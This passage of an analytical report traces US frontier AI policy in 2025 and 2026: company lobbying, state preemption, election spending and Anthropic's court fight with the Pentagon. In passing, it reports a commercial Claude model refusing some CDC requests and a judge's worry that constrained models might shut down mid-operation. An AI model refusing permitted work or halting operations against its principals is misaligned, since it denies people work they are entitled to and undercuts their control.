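| Google | Voluntary, with other countries accepting the results | Override laws that affect frontier models | None for developers when customers misuse a model | Fair use, plus exceptions for data mining | Loosen; Biden's rule burdens US cloud companies |
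| Meta | None reported | Warned that differing state rules raise costs | None reported | An executive order declaring training fair use | No controls on open models |
| Microsoft | None reported | None reported | None reported | Access to government and publicly funded data | Let more countries buy freely, but enforce security rules for data centres |
| Anthropic | Preserve AISI; make tests compulsory if the evidence warrants it | Not a main request | Not a main request | Not a main request | Tighten |

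The entries for Meta and Microsoft rely on PYMNTS, Platformer's *America crafts an AI action plan* and Meyer's *American AI companies have very different ideas about regulation* (2025). "None reported" means that none of the three describes a request on that subject.

### OpenAI's offer

Lehane (2025), OpenAI's vice president for global affairs, used the company's submission to propose a voluntary partnership that the Commerce Department would run, "perhaps by reimagining the US AI Safety Institute". Companies would keep the government informed about their models' risks and abilities, and could have the models tested at secure federal sites. In return, the government would share classified intelligence about threats, protect any information the companies shared, and make it easier for them to win federal contracts. The companies would also get protection from liability, including exemption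 from state rules on the security of frontier models. Lehane's example of such a rule was SB 1047, which Newsom had already vetoed.

OpenAI had already promised much of what it was now offering. Meyer points out that most of the leading developers had agreed to such testing when Biden was president, and OpenAI had also signed an agreement with AISI. In 2023 and 2024 the companies had gained credibility and a role in writing the rules, and now OpenAI wanted legal relief as well.

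This looks more like a contingent alliance than a durable partnership. A company that thought federal testing was necessary for safety would have no obvious reason to ask for more in return when the government changed. OpenAI could reply that a voluntary scheme needs incentives, because a company that opens its models to officials takes on burdens that its rivals can avoid. That is a fair point, but compulsory testing would have solved the same problem, and Altman had asked for it two years before.

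As evidence of how serious the threat from the states was, Lehane wrote that legislators had introduced 781 AI-related bills that year. That total is a poor measure of the threat to frontier models, because it covers AI bills of every kind and most bills never become law. The exemption he wanted applied only to rules on frontier model security, which he did not count separately. Tech Brew (2025) noted that the request was consistent with OpenAI's opposition to SB 1047. OpenAI had argued in 2024 that federal agencies should handle the risks from frontier models, but it had not then proposed letting companies escape state law by joining a scheme with no compulsory duties.

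Congress could override state laws with a binding national standard that states could not add to, giving developers one set of duties instead of several. Or it could stop states from regulating without imposing any binding rules of its own, which would deregulate frontier models. OpenAI's March 2025 proposal was close to deregulation, since the federal arrangement it offered in place of state laws was "purely voluntary and optional".

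Some of the proposal became policy that June, when Lutnick's mandate for CAISI included a single contact point for industry, voluntary agreements and a search for back doors in foreign models. OpenAI's letter was not necessarily the reason, since other companies and officials may have had the same ideas. Lutnick could not grant the exemption from state law, which would take an act of Congress, as Lehane acknowledged in a footnote.

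### Google and responsibility for misuse

Google complained in its *Response to the National Science Foundation’s and Office of Science & Technology* (2025) that AI policy had for too long "paid disproportionate attention to the risks". It still wanted the government to be able to evaluate frontier models in fields where the government had special expertise, such as cyberattacks and chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons. Google asked NIST to create voluntary tests for major risks, do research on safeguards that are hard to remove, and help build a private testing industry.

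Google's most distinctive idea was "home government" testing. A developer would work with its own government on a narrow set of rigorous tests, and other countries would accept the results instead of running their own. This would spare companies a lot of repeated testing and give the American testers more influence abroad. It would also leave a foreign regulator dependent on an American test even if the regulator doubted its quality.

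Google asked the administration to support federal legislation that would override state laws affecting frontier models. It wanted a "unified national framework" focused on national security but did not specify what developers would have to do under it. Meyer interprets Google as willing to accept federal regulation of particular uses of AI, such as in health care, as long as developers were not responsible for misuse of their tools. Such a framework would put few duties on a company for building a dangerous general-purpose model. Google also wrote that governments should generally not impose "regulatory checkpoints" on the development of the underlying models, which would rule out a licence like the one Altman had proposed in 2023.

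Google argued from a reasonable principle, that whoever has most control over a step in building or using an AI system should be responsible for that step. A developer often cannot see what a customer does with its model, so Google said the developer should not be liable for the customer's misuse. Platformer gave the example of someone using a future version of Gemini to create a new pathogen. But the developer chooses the model's safeguards and decides when to release it, so by Google's principle it should be responsible for those decisions, even if a customer is responsible for the attack. SB 1047 was an attempt to divide responsibility in roughly this way, based on whether the developer had taken reasonable care.

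### Anthropic and compulsory testing

Anthropic (2025) wanted the government to be able to test any powerful model quickly, foreign or domestic. It asked the White House to preserve AISI, build on the institute's agreements with companies, and provide classified computing facilities and a team with expertise in both AI and national security. The company reported that its Claude 3.7 Sonnet model showed "concerning improvements" in its capacity to support parts of biological weapons development. It had found these improvements in its own tests and confirmed them in voluntary exercises with the American and British institutes.

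Anthropic wrote that developers "should be required" to test for critical national security risks if there was evidence that AI systems posed them. Neither OpenAI nor Google proposed anything similar. But Anthropic placed this requirement after the government had built the capacity to gather and weigh the evidence. It asked for less than SB 1047, a bill it had cautiously supported the previous August, and it did not make state laws a main topic. The company had either become more cautious about what it asked for, or judged that this White House would reject a direct request for regulation.

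Elsewhere in their submissions, Anthropic and Google both risked a little political goodwill by supporting some of Biden's AI policies. Anthropic encouraged the White House to build on Biden's 2024 national security memorandum on AI, which Trump's advisers were then reviewing for possible repeal. Google recommended keeping the restrictions and risk-management practices that Biden's officials had written for national security uses of AI.

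### Safety in the language of competition with China

Platformer found the word "safety" once each in the submissions from OpenAI and Google, never in Meta's, and in Anthropic's only in connection with AISI. The count for OpenAI is a little low, since Lehane also mentioned safety and security standards bodies and "pro-growth safety and security policies". But Platformer was right about the general change, as companies that had signed the *Frontier AI Safety Commitments* ten months earlier now wrote mostly about national security and China.

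The companies largely stopped asking for any duties on themselves. Their change of vocabulary matters less than it may seem. Anthropic asked for much the same tests as before but gave reasons that the new officials were more likely to accept. Google and OpenAI still named weapons and cyberattacks as risks of frontier models.

In January 2025 the Chinese developer DeepSeek released R1, a freely available model that came close to the best American ones in some respects. Three American companies used it to argue for three different policies. Anthropic found that R1 answered most questions about making biological weapons, even when the questioner's intent was plainly malicious, and cited this as a reason for the government to test models. OpenAI's Lehane argued that if Chinese developers could train on any data they liked and Americans could not, "the race for AI is effectively over". Meta warned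 that export controls on open models would let DeepSeek set the standard that the rest of the world builds on. R1 gave OpenAI and Meta a better argument for policies they already wanted. Platformer observed that both had been lobbying for them before DeepSeek was widely known.

The developers' positions on chips also followed their business interests fairly closely. In January 2025 Biden's Commerce Department issued a rule that sorted countries into three tiers. Fewer than 20 trusted countries could buy unlimited American AI chips, most others faced limits, and China and a few more were largely shut out. Google, which sells cloud computing around the world, thought the rule imposed "disproportionate burdens on U.S. cloud service providers". Microsoft, which also sells cloud computing, wanted more countries in the top tier. It also wanted the government to enforce a requirement that the most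 advanced chips go only to data centres that Washington had certified as secure. Microsoft's reason, Meyer reports, was that Chinese companies could otherwise rent the chips from small providers in Asia and the Middle East. Those providers also compete with Microsoft, so enforcement would have helped its business, as regulation helps the bootleggers in Yandle's theory.

Anthropic wanted tighter limits. It asked the government to ban sales to China of the H20, a chip that Nvidia had designed to comply with earlier American controls. It also wanted a lower limit on orders that could go to middle-tier countries without review, then 1,700 of Nvidia's H100 chips, or about $40 million worth. Anthropic buys chips and does not sell them, so it had less to lose than Nvidia or the cloud companies, and it would benefit from weaker Chinese competitors. Commercial position does not fully explain why it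 differed from OpenAI, which also bought chips and had Chinese competitors but mainly wanted wider sales to friendly countries.

*Honest Brokers in AI Regulation* (2026) examined the evidence that people cite in public comments on AI and found that businesses cited significantly less of every type than other organisations did. Businesses relied mostly on websites, and when they did cite research, it was often their own. These findings only partly fit one common account of regulatory capture, the bending of regulation to serve the regulated firms instead of the public. In that account, companies know more than the government and use public comments to feed it their own evidence. The study locates the risk in a small set of organisations that repeatedly introduce their own evidence, rather than in industry as a whole.

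This finding only partly fits the March submissions. Anthropic supported its requests with its own test results, which officials could not easily have got elsewhere. Lehane's argument about state laws relied on a news report's count of bills. A company can also influence officials through private meetings or campaign donations, which leave no citations to examine.

### Altman's second appearance

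Altman returned to the Senate on 8 May 2025 for a hearing that Ted Cruz, the Republican chairman of the commerce committee, had titled *Winning the AI Race* (2025). The other witnesses were executives from Microsoft, the chip designer AMD and the data-centre company CoreWeave.

When Cruz asked how harmful it would be if the United States followed Europe and made companies get the government's approval in advance, Altman said it would be disastrous. He also said OpenAI would struggle to comply with fifty different sets of state rules, and that he favoured a single, light-touch federal approach.

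The question was leading, since Cruz had described the European approach as heavy-handed, and Altman could consistently oppose one form of approval and support another. But the licence Altman had requested in 2023 was itself a form of prior approval, and in his answer he didn't propose a better-designed licence or repeat his call for independent audits. By Sabatier's standard he had given up more than a secondary belief, because he was no longer asking for any compulsory check on whether a model was safe to release.

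New evidence might have changed his mind, since two more years of model releases had passed without the kind of catastrophe he had worried about in 2023, and DeepSeek had made the American lead look smaller. But OpenAI's own submission still listed weapons and cyberattacks among the risks that frontier models made worse. The company had dropped only the demands that had followed from those risks, as one would expect from a member of a contingent alliance.

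### The ten-year moratorium

Later in May the House of Representatives passed Trump's main budget bill, which included a ten-year moratorium on most state regulation of AI. The moratorium was much closer to deregulation than to a national standard, because it would have stopped states from enforcing many of their AI laws without adding federal rules for frontier models to replace them.

The large developers took different positions:

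- Press reports in June named Google, Meta and Microsoft, along with Amazon, among the companies whose lobbyists were asking senators to keep the moratorium. For Google and Meta this matched their complaints about state laws in March.
- OpenAI had asked for a federal override that covered only frontier model security and came with a voluntary testing scheme. The moratorium was broader and had no such scheme attached. When Cruz mentioned a ten-year pause at the May hearing, Altman said he was not sure what it would mean, but he welcomed a single federal approach.
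- Anthropic opposed it. Dario Amodei argued that ten years was far too long for a technology changing so quickly, and proposed a federal transparency standard instead.

Senators first tried to save the moratorium by making it a condition of some federal broadband funding, so a state could keep its AI laws if it gave up the money. Cruz and Marsha Blackburn, a Republican from Tennessee, then negotiated a shorter, five-year version with exceptions for laws on child safety and some other matters. Blackburn withdrew her support, and on 1 July the Senate voted 99–1 to remove the provision.

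Fewer senators disliked the idea than that vote suggests, since even Cruz voted to remove the moratorium once the compromise had collapsed. Still, the episode shows a limit to the developers' influence, because they could not get their most important request through the Senate even with a sympathetic president and a Republican majority in both chambers. Republican governors and state legislators wanted to keep their own powers, and many conservatives distrusted large technology companies as much as Democrats did.

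### The order against state AI laws

The White House kept trying to curb state AI laws. In its July Action Plan, it threatened to limit some funding for states with burdensome AI rules. Trump went further on 11 December 2025, when he signed Executive Order 14365. He told the attorney general to set up a task force to challenge state AI laws in court, and the Commerce Department to list the laws it considered too onerous. States with laws on the list could lose some broadband money.

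An executive order cannot by itself cancel a state law, so each of these measures works indirectly. The task force has to persuade a judge that a particular law is unconstitutional or conflicts with existing federal law. To override state laws directly, Trump needed Congress, and he told his advisers to draft a bill that would set a single national framework but leave some subjects, including child safety, to the states.

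The order gave developers some of what they had asked for in March, but it may have been less useful than it looked. Companies still had to comply with each state law until a court struck it down, and they now also had to guess which laws would survive, the kind of uncertainty Lehane had complained about. Meanwhile, California and New York both enacted laws on frontier models, so by 2026 having no laws was no longer an option for developers.

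### OpenAI's federal blueprint

On 2 June 2026 OpenAI published *Democratic Governance of Frontier AI*, a plan very different from its letter of the year before. The company calls for "more than voluntary commitments" and asks Congress to copy and extend the requirements in California's SB 53, New York's RAISE Act and an Illinois bill, SB 315. It describes this approach as "reverse federalism", meaning that states try out rules first and Congress then adopts the ones the states agree on.

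| Subject | OpenAI, March 2025 | OpenAI, June 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Federal testing | Voluntary | Compulsory before release for the most capable models, once CAISI is ready |
| Power to stop a release | None | None |
| Independent audits | Not proposed | Yearly for large developers |
| State laws on frontier risks | Override for companies in a voluntary scheme | Override once binding federal rules are in place |
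| Liability | Protection for participating companies | No "blanket safe harbors" for severe harms |

The blueprint would require developers to evaluate their models for help with cyberattacks and weapons, loss of human control, and progress towards recursive self-improvement, in which AI speeds up the development of better AI. They would also have to publish safety frameworks, report serious incidents, secure their model weights and protect employees who raised concerns. Companies that broke the rules would face "enforceable consequences", though OpenAI did not say how severe these should be.

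OpenAI wanted CAISI to become a permanent institution with its own legal powers and budget. CAISI would test each of the most capable models before release and recommend ways to reduce the risks. The developer would have to publish the findings and explain how it had responded. This would have prevented the pause in CAISI's public reports that began the same month. OpenAI also wanted CAISI to certify outside assessors, who would periodically examine the companies' security, their internal use of powerful models and their progress towards self-improving AI.

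The proposal would be weak if CAISI were slow or found something alarming. CAISI would have to finish each test by a legal deadline, and if it missed the deadline for lack of staff or equipment, the developer could release the model without penalty. The testing duty would therefore achieve very little if Congress underfunded CAISI. Even if CAISI finished in time and judged the model dangerous, the company would still decide whether to release it. OpenAI argued that new duties should come gradually, as CAISI gained expertise and credibility. This caution was sensible given CAISI's small budget, but it left compulsory testing without a start date.

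Many of these requirements, including the yearly outside audits and incident reports, resemble those of SB 1047, which OpenAI opposed in 2024. This similarity supports OpenAI's earlier claim that it objected to states enforcing such rules, not to the rules. The clearest remaining difference is that SB 1047 would have barred developers from releasing models that posed an unreasonable risk.

The timing suggests a more self-interested motive. By June 2026 OpenAI already had to comply with California's law and would soon have to comply with New York's. A federal law with similar requirements would add little to its costs and would free it from any stricter rules the states might write later. The blueprint would also bar federal agencies from using frontier systems that had not gone through a recognised evaluation, which would help American companies that already worked with CAISI.

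But self-interest does not easily explain the whole proposal. Its compulsory federal tests and regular outside assessments of the company's internal use of its models both went beyond what the states required. OpenAI also said it had changed its mind because models had begun to show worrying abilities in cyberattacks and to speed up AI research, a reason that had some basis in events. If it still supported compulsory tests in a bill that left state laws alone, that would suggest it holds the new position firmly.

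According to Tech Policy Press, Google has also proposed a special regulatory institution for frontier AI. In March 2025 it had asked only for voluntary evaluations. Tech Policy Press criticises the proposal for dividing AI harms into exceptional ones, which would go to the new regulator, and familiar ones, which would stay mostly under existing law. A company can accept strict rules on rare catastrophes and still use them to draw attention away from more common harms. Safety researchers might accept such an arrangement more readily than the consumer and civil rights groups that helped shape Biden's wider agenda.

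### Money in the 2026 elections

In August 2025, a month after the moratorium failed, Andreessen Horowitz and OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, were among the backers of a new super PAC called Leading the Future. A super PAC is a political committee that can raise and spend unlimited sums on elections but cannot give money to candidates. Leading the Future started with more than $100 million pledged. It supported candidates of both parties who wanted a light national framework for AI and opposed those who favoured stricter state laws.

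Meta set up its own committees, including one for California, and concentrated on state elections, which made sense for a company worried about state rules.

Anthropic funded the opposing side, giving $40 million to Public First Action, a group that supports candidates of both parties who favour safeguards on AI. Amodei also made a personal gift. One of the group's leaders, the former Democratic congressman Brad Carson, also runs Americans for Responsible Innovation, the safety group that had welcomed parts of Trump's Action Plan.

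The largest overall figure, over $180 million, comes from *The AI Industry's Influence Operation* (29 September 2026) by Campaign Legal Center, which campaigns for stricter rules on political money. The figure covers gifts to industry-affiliated super PACs and to "dark money" groups, which spend on elections without disclosing their donors. It includes gifts from companies such as OpenAI and Anthropic and from individuals including Altman, Brockman, Marc Andreessen and Ben Horowitz.

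The $180 million therefore doesn't measure spending against regulation alone. If the total includes all of Anthropic's $40 million, more than a fifth of it came from a company that wanted more safeguards. The total also excludes ordinary lobbying and AI companies' donations to Trump's inauguration. The true amount may be higher because dark money groups can hide their donors.

Campaign Legal Center compares the campaign to that of the cryptocurrency industry, which spent heavily on elections and lobbying to resist strict oversight. The comparison fits Leading the Future well, but it fits the AI industry as a whole less well because leading AI companies were spending money to defeat each other's candidates.

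### What the money can show about motive

Leading the Future's first target was Alex Bores, a New York State Assembly member who had sponsored the RAISE Act and was running in the Democratic primary for a Manhattan seat in Congress. Public First Action's side backed him, and the contest became a test of whether a politician could regulate frontier developers and still win the next election.

OpenAI published its blueprint in the same month as that primary, and recommended the RAISE Act as part of the foundation for a federal law. Meanwhile, a super PAC that OpenAI's president had helped to fund was trying to defeat the act's sponsor. There are innocent explanations. Brockman gave his own money, Andreessen Horowitz had at least as much say in the super PAC, and one can like a rule but think that only Congress should make it. Still, a legislator in another state considering a similar law would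 probably have paid more attention to the advertisements against Bores than to the blueprint.

The donations show what donors wanted from politicians and roughly how much they wanted it, but not why. Brockman may sincerely believe that a patchwork of state laws would hand China the lead in AI, but he would also profit if OpenAI grew faster. Anthropic may fear catastrophe, but it may also benefit from a reputation for caution or from rules that its rivals would find harder to meet. In each case, a sincere believer would have given about the same as someone protecting an investment.

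The sums were too small to be much of a financial sacrifice. Campaign Legal Center values OpenAI and Anthropic at close to $1 trillion each. Anthropic's $40 million is about 0.004% of that, and a law could easily raise or lower the company's value by more. The spending probably hurt Anthropic more politically than financially, because the company was financing opponents of the White House's position on state laws when it was already in conflict with the administration.

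The split between the two companies is better evidence of their motives than what either one spent. If lobbying simply followed the business model, their similar businesses should have put them on the same side, here and in the dispute over SB 1047, just as Google and Microsoft were largely on the same side over the moratorium. The difference must come at least partly from something else, such as their leaders' beliefs about the danger, how each company wants customers and recruits to see it, or how much each expected to gain from good relations with Trump.

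## How did Anthropic and the independent safety groups respond?

Anthropic kept cooperating with the Trump administration where it could. But it supported a California safety law, SB 53, and in February 2026 it refused to let the military use its models for two purposes. The administration then tried to end all federal use of Anthropic's products. Independent safety groups had no contracts or unreleased models to bargain with, and from 2025 they worked mainly through state legislatures, courts and public campaigns. They disagreed among themselves about whether AI developers could still be partners.

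### Sacks's accusation

On 14 October 2025 David Sacks, a venture capitalist who advised Trump on AI, accused Anthropic on X of "a sophisticated regulatory capture strategy based on fear-mongering". He also called the company "principally responsible" for a frenzy of state regulation that he said was hurting start-ups (Pietsch, 2025, *Anthropic Is Running a Strategy Based on Fear-Mongering*). Sacks was replying to Jack Clark, Anthropic's head of policy, who had shared an essay about being "deeply afraid" of where AI was heading (Lee, 2025, *Anthropic's AI Principles Make It a White House Target*). Clark found the attack "perplexing" because he thought the company and the administration agreed on a great deal (The Decoder, *Trump's AI advisor accuses Anthropic of "regulatory capture"*).

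There is a serious argument behind Sacks's short post. Many costs of complying with a safety rule are about the same for small and large companies. A $1 million audit would take a tenth of the revenue of a start-up that earns $10 million a year, but about one seven-thousandth of Anthropic's, which was then running at $7 billion a year. A company can also ask for rules that match what it already does, so that only its competitors have to change. Warning that a product is dangerously powerful also advertises its power. Anthropic's executives could sincerely believe their warnings and still profit in all these ways.

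The main evidence against Sacks is SB 53, the law that Anthropic supported. Governor Newsom signed it in September 2025, a year after vetoing SB 1047. The law requires the largest developers to publish their safety protocols. Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, wrote that it exempts companies with revenue below $500 million a year and that Anthropic had proposed an early version of this exemption. He slightly overstated the exemption, since smaller developers still have some duties if they train a model above the law's computing threshold, but very few start-ups can afford to do that.

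SB 53 could still have helped Anthropic against its large competitors, some of which published less about safety. But Google, Meta and OpenAI could easily afford to comply, so Anthropic probably gained more in reputation than in market share. Start-ups have more reason to worry that legislators will lower the threshold later, or that dozens of states will write slightly different rules. Sacks had a reasonable point about these risks, although it applies more to state regulation in general than to Anthropic.

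His claim that Anthropic was mainly responsible for the state bills is weak. Most of the bills did not concern frontier models, and independent groups had sponsored the most ambitious one that did, SB 1047. In *White House feud with Anthropic reveals broader AI safety concerns*, Albergotti (2025) also doubted that safety was just one company's commercial tactic, and called that claim convenient for people who want AI to develop faster. Geoffrey Hinton and Yoshua Bengio had been giving warnings similar to Anthropic's without a frontier company to promote.

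### Anthropic's reply

Amodei published his reply a week later. Nextgov's *Anthropic CEO defends support for AI regulations, alignment with Trump policies* (2025) presents it as a response to Sacks, though Amodei did not name him. In *A statement from Dario Amodei on Anthropic's commitment to American AI leadership* (2025), he mostly listed points of agreement with the administration. Anthropic had a Pentagon agreement worth up to $200 million, offered Claude to federal agencies for $1, and had praised the AI Action Plan. Amodei quoted Vice President Vance approvingly and noted that Anthropic employed Republicans as well as Democrats. He also cited a study by the Manhattan Institute, a conservative think tank, that found an earlier Claude model less politically biased than most competitors.

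He gave up very little on regulation. He still preferred a single federal standard, but said Anthropic had supported SB 53 because AI was moving too fast to wait for Congress. He thought selling advanced chips to China was a much greater threat to America's lead than one state law that applied only to the largest companies. Anthropic had also stopped selling its services to Chinese-controlled companies, which he said cost it significant revenue.

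Anthropic had taken a similar approach in its March submission to the White House, but the approach had limits. Nolan (2025) reported in *Reid Hoffman rallies behind Anthropic in clash with Trump administration* that Hoffman, a co-founder of LinkedIn and a prominent Democratic donor, had defended the company, which probably did not help it look less partisan to Republicans.

Anthropic kept trying to work with the government. On 2 December its head of national security, Tarun Chhabra, testified to a Senate subcommittee under the title *Countering China’s Challenge to American AI Leadership* (Chhabra, 2025). On 4 December Amodei met administration officials and senators of both parties, which *Anthropic’s Dario Amodei on relationship-repair tour in DC* (Jones, 2025) described as an effort to mend relations. Anthropic was also negotiating a contract with the Pentagon that day, and those talks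 ended much worse.

### The Pentagon's ultimatum

Military and intelligence agencies had been using Claude since 2024. Anthropic's terms for the Pentagon allowed foreign intelligence analysis and offensive cyber operations, but had always ruled out lethal autonomous warfare and mass surveillance of Americans. According to the U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California's *Order on Cross Motions for Summary Judgment* (2026), these limits existed only in the contract. Anthropic could not see what the Pentagon asked Claude to do and had no technical means of stopping it. The Pentagon had given the company a top-secret clearance while these limits were in place.

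In autumn 2025 the Pentagon asked Anthropic to remove all its restrictions and accept a clause allowing "all lawful uses". Anthropic agreed to drop most of them but kept the two on autonomous killing and surveillance. Amodei explained why in emails to Emil Michael, the under secretary handling the talks. He thought Claude was not reliable enough for autonomous killing, where a mistake could be very grave. He also thought AI made possible kinds of surveillance that lawmakers had not foreseen, so "lawful" was too weak a limit.

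On 24 February 2026 Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth met Amodei. Hegseth praised Claude's "exquisite capabilities" and called Anthropic's concerns "understandable", but gave the company until 5 p.m. on 27 February to accept the clause. If it refused, he would designate it a supply-chain risk and cut it off from the Pentagon, the Pentagon's partners and other agencies. He might instead invoke the Defense Production Act, the law behind Biden's reporting rule, to force Anthropic to supply Claude without restrictions. The two threats are hard to reconcile, because they imply that the company is both a danger to national security and essential to it.

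Amodei publicly refused on 26 February. The next afternoon Trump called Anthropic a "RADICAL LEFT, WOKE COMPANY" and told every federal agency to stop using its technology, though the Pentagon and some other agencies had six months to phase it out. About an hour later Hegseth announced the designation and barred all military contractors from doing any business with Anthropic, even on work unrelated to the military. The company received formal notice on 4 March. That morning Michael emailed Amodei about new contract language and said he thought they were "very close."

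The government has a case even if Anthropic would never commit sabotage. Commanders need to know in advance that a system will carry out any lawful order, and elected leaders have a better claim than a company to decide which lawful operations the country undertakes. Thayer (2026), in *AFPI Responds to Federal Court’s Ruling*, a statement from the pro-Trump America First Policy Institute, accepted that a company may criticise the government and turn down its business, but objected to a supplier keeping control over lawful uses of something the military relies on. Michael said Anthropic had told officials in December that they would have to call the company in real time to get an exception. A model can also refuse a request without anyone at the company intervening. The commercial version of Claude had refused some requests from the Centers for Disease Control and Prevention in 2025, although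 the Pentagon used a different version.

Anthropic replied that the Pentagon could buy from another supplier if it disliked the terms. Hegseth said he had many other suppliers, and Amodei had repeatedly offered to help with a handover. Switching suppliers would have protected the Pentagon's control over its operations without stopping a defence contractor from using Claude to write its payroll software.

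### Two courts, two answers

Hegseth had relied on two laws. On 9 March, Anthropic challenged the first in a California court and the second in a Washington court (Anthropic, 2026).

| | Federal district court, San Francisco | Federal appeals court, Washington |
|---|---|---|
| Law behind the designation | A military procurement law dating from 2010 | Federal Acquisition Supply Chain Security Act of 2018 |
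| Early ruling | 26 March: suspended the designation | 8 April: refused to suspend the designation |
| Main ruling | 27 August: for Anthropic on almost every claim | 25 September: for the Pentagon, 2–1 |
| Did the government unlawfully retaliate? | Yes | No |

In San Francisco, Judge Rita Lin concluded that officials had wanted to make a public example of Anthropic for criticising them. Congress had written the 2010 law to stop adversaries from sabotaging or subverting military systems. In his four-page justification, Michael raised the possibility of hidden back doors, but the government later retreated from that claim. Lin found no dispute that Anthropic could not reach, change or shut down a model once the Pentagon had installed it. The main reason left was that officials did not trust the company, partly because of its "increasingly hostile manner through the press". She held that the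 government had violated Anthropic's rights to free speech and due process, though she agreed that the Pentagon may choose its own suppliers.

The appeals court's majority, however, thought it reasonable to designate a company that had refused to allow the two uses, according to Defense News' *US appeals court upholds Pentagon’s blacklisting of Anthropic* (2026). It also rejected the claim that Hegseth had punished Anthropic for its views. Judge Gregory Katsas wrote of the "deeply sobering prospect" that overly constrained models might shut down and cause military operations to fail. Judge Karen LeCraft Henderson dissented.

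The courts mainly disagreed about what Hegseth was reacting to. A company's public criticism is protected speech, while its refusal to sign a contract clause is a business decision that a customer may take into account. In their April order, reproduced by The Volokh Conspiracy (2026), the appeals judges had already called the refusal the "impetus" for the designation. Lin gave more weight to what Trump, Hegseth and Michael had written about the company's attitude. Hegseth probably had both motives, since he threatened the company over the contract in private and then denounced its "arrogance" in public.

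Both rulings could stand at once. In an early September filing, summarised in MLex's *US government says Anthropic's court win doesn't overturn risk designation* (2026), the government had argued that the designations were "distinct agency actions". Lin's ruling also blocked Trump's government-wide ban and Hegseth's order to contractors, while the appeals court let the Pentagon keep excluding Anthropic under the 2018 law.

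On 13 October Anthropic asked the full appeals court to rehear the case. It argued that the decision would expose American companies to punishment for refusing Pentagon demands, according to Law360's *Anthropic Urges DC Circ. To Revisit Defense Supply Risk Ban*. The court had not decided whether to rehear the case by 20 November, when Morse (2026) predicted in *The D.C. Circuit Curbed Pro-executive Panels Before. Is Anthropic’s Case Next?* that it would probably agree. Morse noted that in three major cases since 2018 the full court had reversed rulings that had favoured the executive.

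### What a fight over military use can show

Anthropic's refusal is the clearest example since the policy reversal of a developer accepting large losses for a principle. It had three days' warning of what Hegseth would do, and it says the designation cost it billions of dollars in business and damaged its reputation before a planned share offering. Standing firm may have won it some customers and recruits, but it could hardly have expected them to make up for losing the federal government and its contractors.

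But the coalition of 2023 and 2024 had never agreed on that principle. Its members had worked on how the government should check companies' products, whereas in the Pentagon dispute a company was trying to limit how the government used a product it had already bought. The White House commitments placed no limits on how armed forces could use AI. Someone could worry a great deal about models escaping human control and still think generals should choose their own weapons, or oppose mass surveillance without believing that AI threatens civilisation.

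The Civil Rights Litigation Clearinghouse's *Anthropic PBC v. United States Department of War* lists outside briefs from supporters of Anthropic including the American Civil Liberties Union, the libertarian Cato Institute, former military secretaries, 149 former judges and a group of Catholic theologians. Few of these supporters work mainly on catastrophic risks from AI. Dean Ball, who helped write Trump's AI Action Plan, also supported Anthropic. Thayer filed the only brief listed for the government.

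Technology trade associations also joined in, for reasons that had little to do with AI safety. The Computer & Communications Industry Association complained in *D.C. Circuit’s Anthropic Decision Expands the Range of Activities* (2026) that the appeals ruling left contractors uncertain about what might count as a supply-chain risk, a worry that any company selling to the government could share.

Anthropic's competitors had more mixed incentives. OpenAI announced its own agreement to supply the Pentagon within hours of the break. In a leaked internal memo, Amodei dismissed the safeguards in OpenAI's deal as "safety theater". Yet employees of OpenAI and Google, acting in their personal capacities, filed a brief supporting Anthropic. As in the dispute over SB 1047, some employees' views differed from their company's position.

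Part of the quarrel concerned safety in the coalition's sense. Amodei objected to autonomous weapons on the grounds that Claude might fail without supervision, a problem safety researchers would recognise. Hegseth also attacked the company for the "sanctimonious rhetoric" of effective altruism, a philanthropic movement that has funded much of AI safety research. That attack could make officials suspicious of safety specialists who had nothing to do with the contract. Collin Burns reportedly lost the directorship of CAISI that April because he had worked at Anthropic.

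### OpenAI's subpoenas

In early August 2025, OpenAI served two subpoenas on Encode, the small independent nonprofit that had co-sponsored SB 1047 as Encode Justice. Krietzberg (2025), in *OpenAI's Legal Battlefield*, reports that one was addressed to the organisation and the other to its general counsel, Nathan Calvin. A sheriff's deputy delivered Calvin's to his home at dinner time.

The subpoenas came out of Elon Musk's lawsuit to stop OpenAI from converting into a for-profit company. In its counterclaims, OpenAI (2025) had accused Musk of making it "his project to take down OpenAI". Encode had filed a brief supporting some of Musk's arguments and was also campaigning for SB 53, which the California legislature was still debating.

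Calvin believed that OpenAI was using the lawsuit to intimidate its critics. He said Musk had never funded Encode or spoken to it, and that OpenAI could have found this out by asking Encode. Instead, OpenAI wanted Calvin's private messages with legislators, students and former OpenAI employees. Encode had only three full-time staff, and Calvin called the episode the most stressful of his career.

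Jason Kwon, OpenAI's chief strategy officer, replied that a group that joins a lawsuit should expect questions about who is funding it. He found it odd that a safety organisation would side with Musk, who owned a competing AI company. He also said that the law firm had phoned Calvin to arrange the delivery, that deputies often do such work part-time, and that lawyers normally start with broad requests and then negotiate narrower ones. According to The Decoder, he insisted that OpenAI had not opposed SB 53 and had only offered "comments for harmonization with other standards".

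Kwon released the list of requests, and *OpenAI #15*, a blog post by thezvi that is very critical of the company, reproduces all nine. Six concern Musk or his attempt to buy OpenAI, which fits Kwon's explanation, though two of these also cover Meta and the Future of Life Institute, a nonprofit that Musk once helped to fund. OpenAI went further in the other three, requesting the names of all Encode's donors, everything Encode had about OpenAI's governance, and all its documents on SB 53 "or its potential impact on OpenAI". The last request mentions contacts with Musk only as one example of what to include. Kwon may be right that lawyers routinely write requests this way, but a company that wanted to learn its opponents' lobbying strategy could have used the same words.

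OpenAI had a weaker justification for subpoenaing the Midas Project, a watchdog group that had criticised the conversion. Its founder, Tyler Johnston, said neither he nor the group was involved in the lawsuit. OpenAI still demanded their communications about the company's governance and investors, which in practice would have identified the journalists, congressional offices and former employees they had talked to. Kwon replied that the group's campaign for the same outcome as Musk raised questions about coordination, and that its subpoena did not mention SB 53.

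OpenAI learned little from the subpoenas. Encode's lawyers said that some of the material did not exist and refused to hand over the rest. On 29 August a magistrate judge blocked further inquiries into Musk's offer and Meta's possible role until later in the case (Koenig, 2025, *OpenAI Denied Discovery On Musk's Buy Offer, Meta's Role*). But the subpoenas probably damaged OpenAI's relations with safety researchers. Helen Toner, a former member of OpenAI's board, praised some of the company's safety research but condemned "dishonesty & intimidation tactics" in its policy work.

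### From federal agencies to states, courts and the public

With little to hope for from CAISI under Lutnick's mandate, groups that still wanted binding rules had better prospects in the states.

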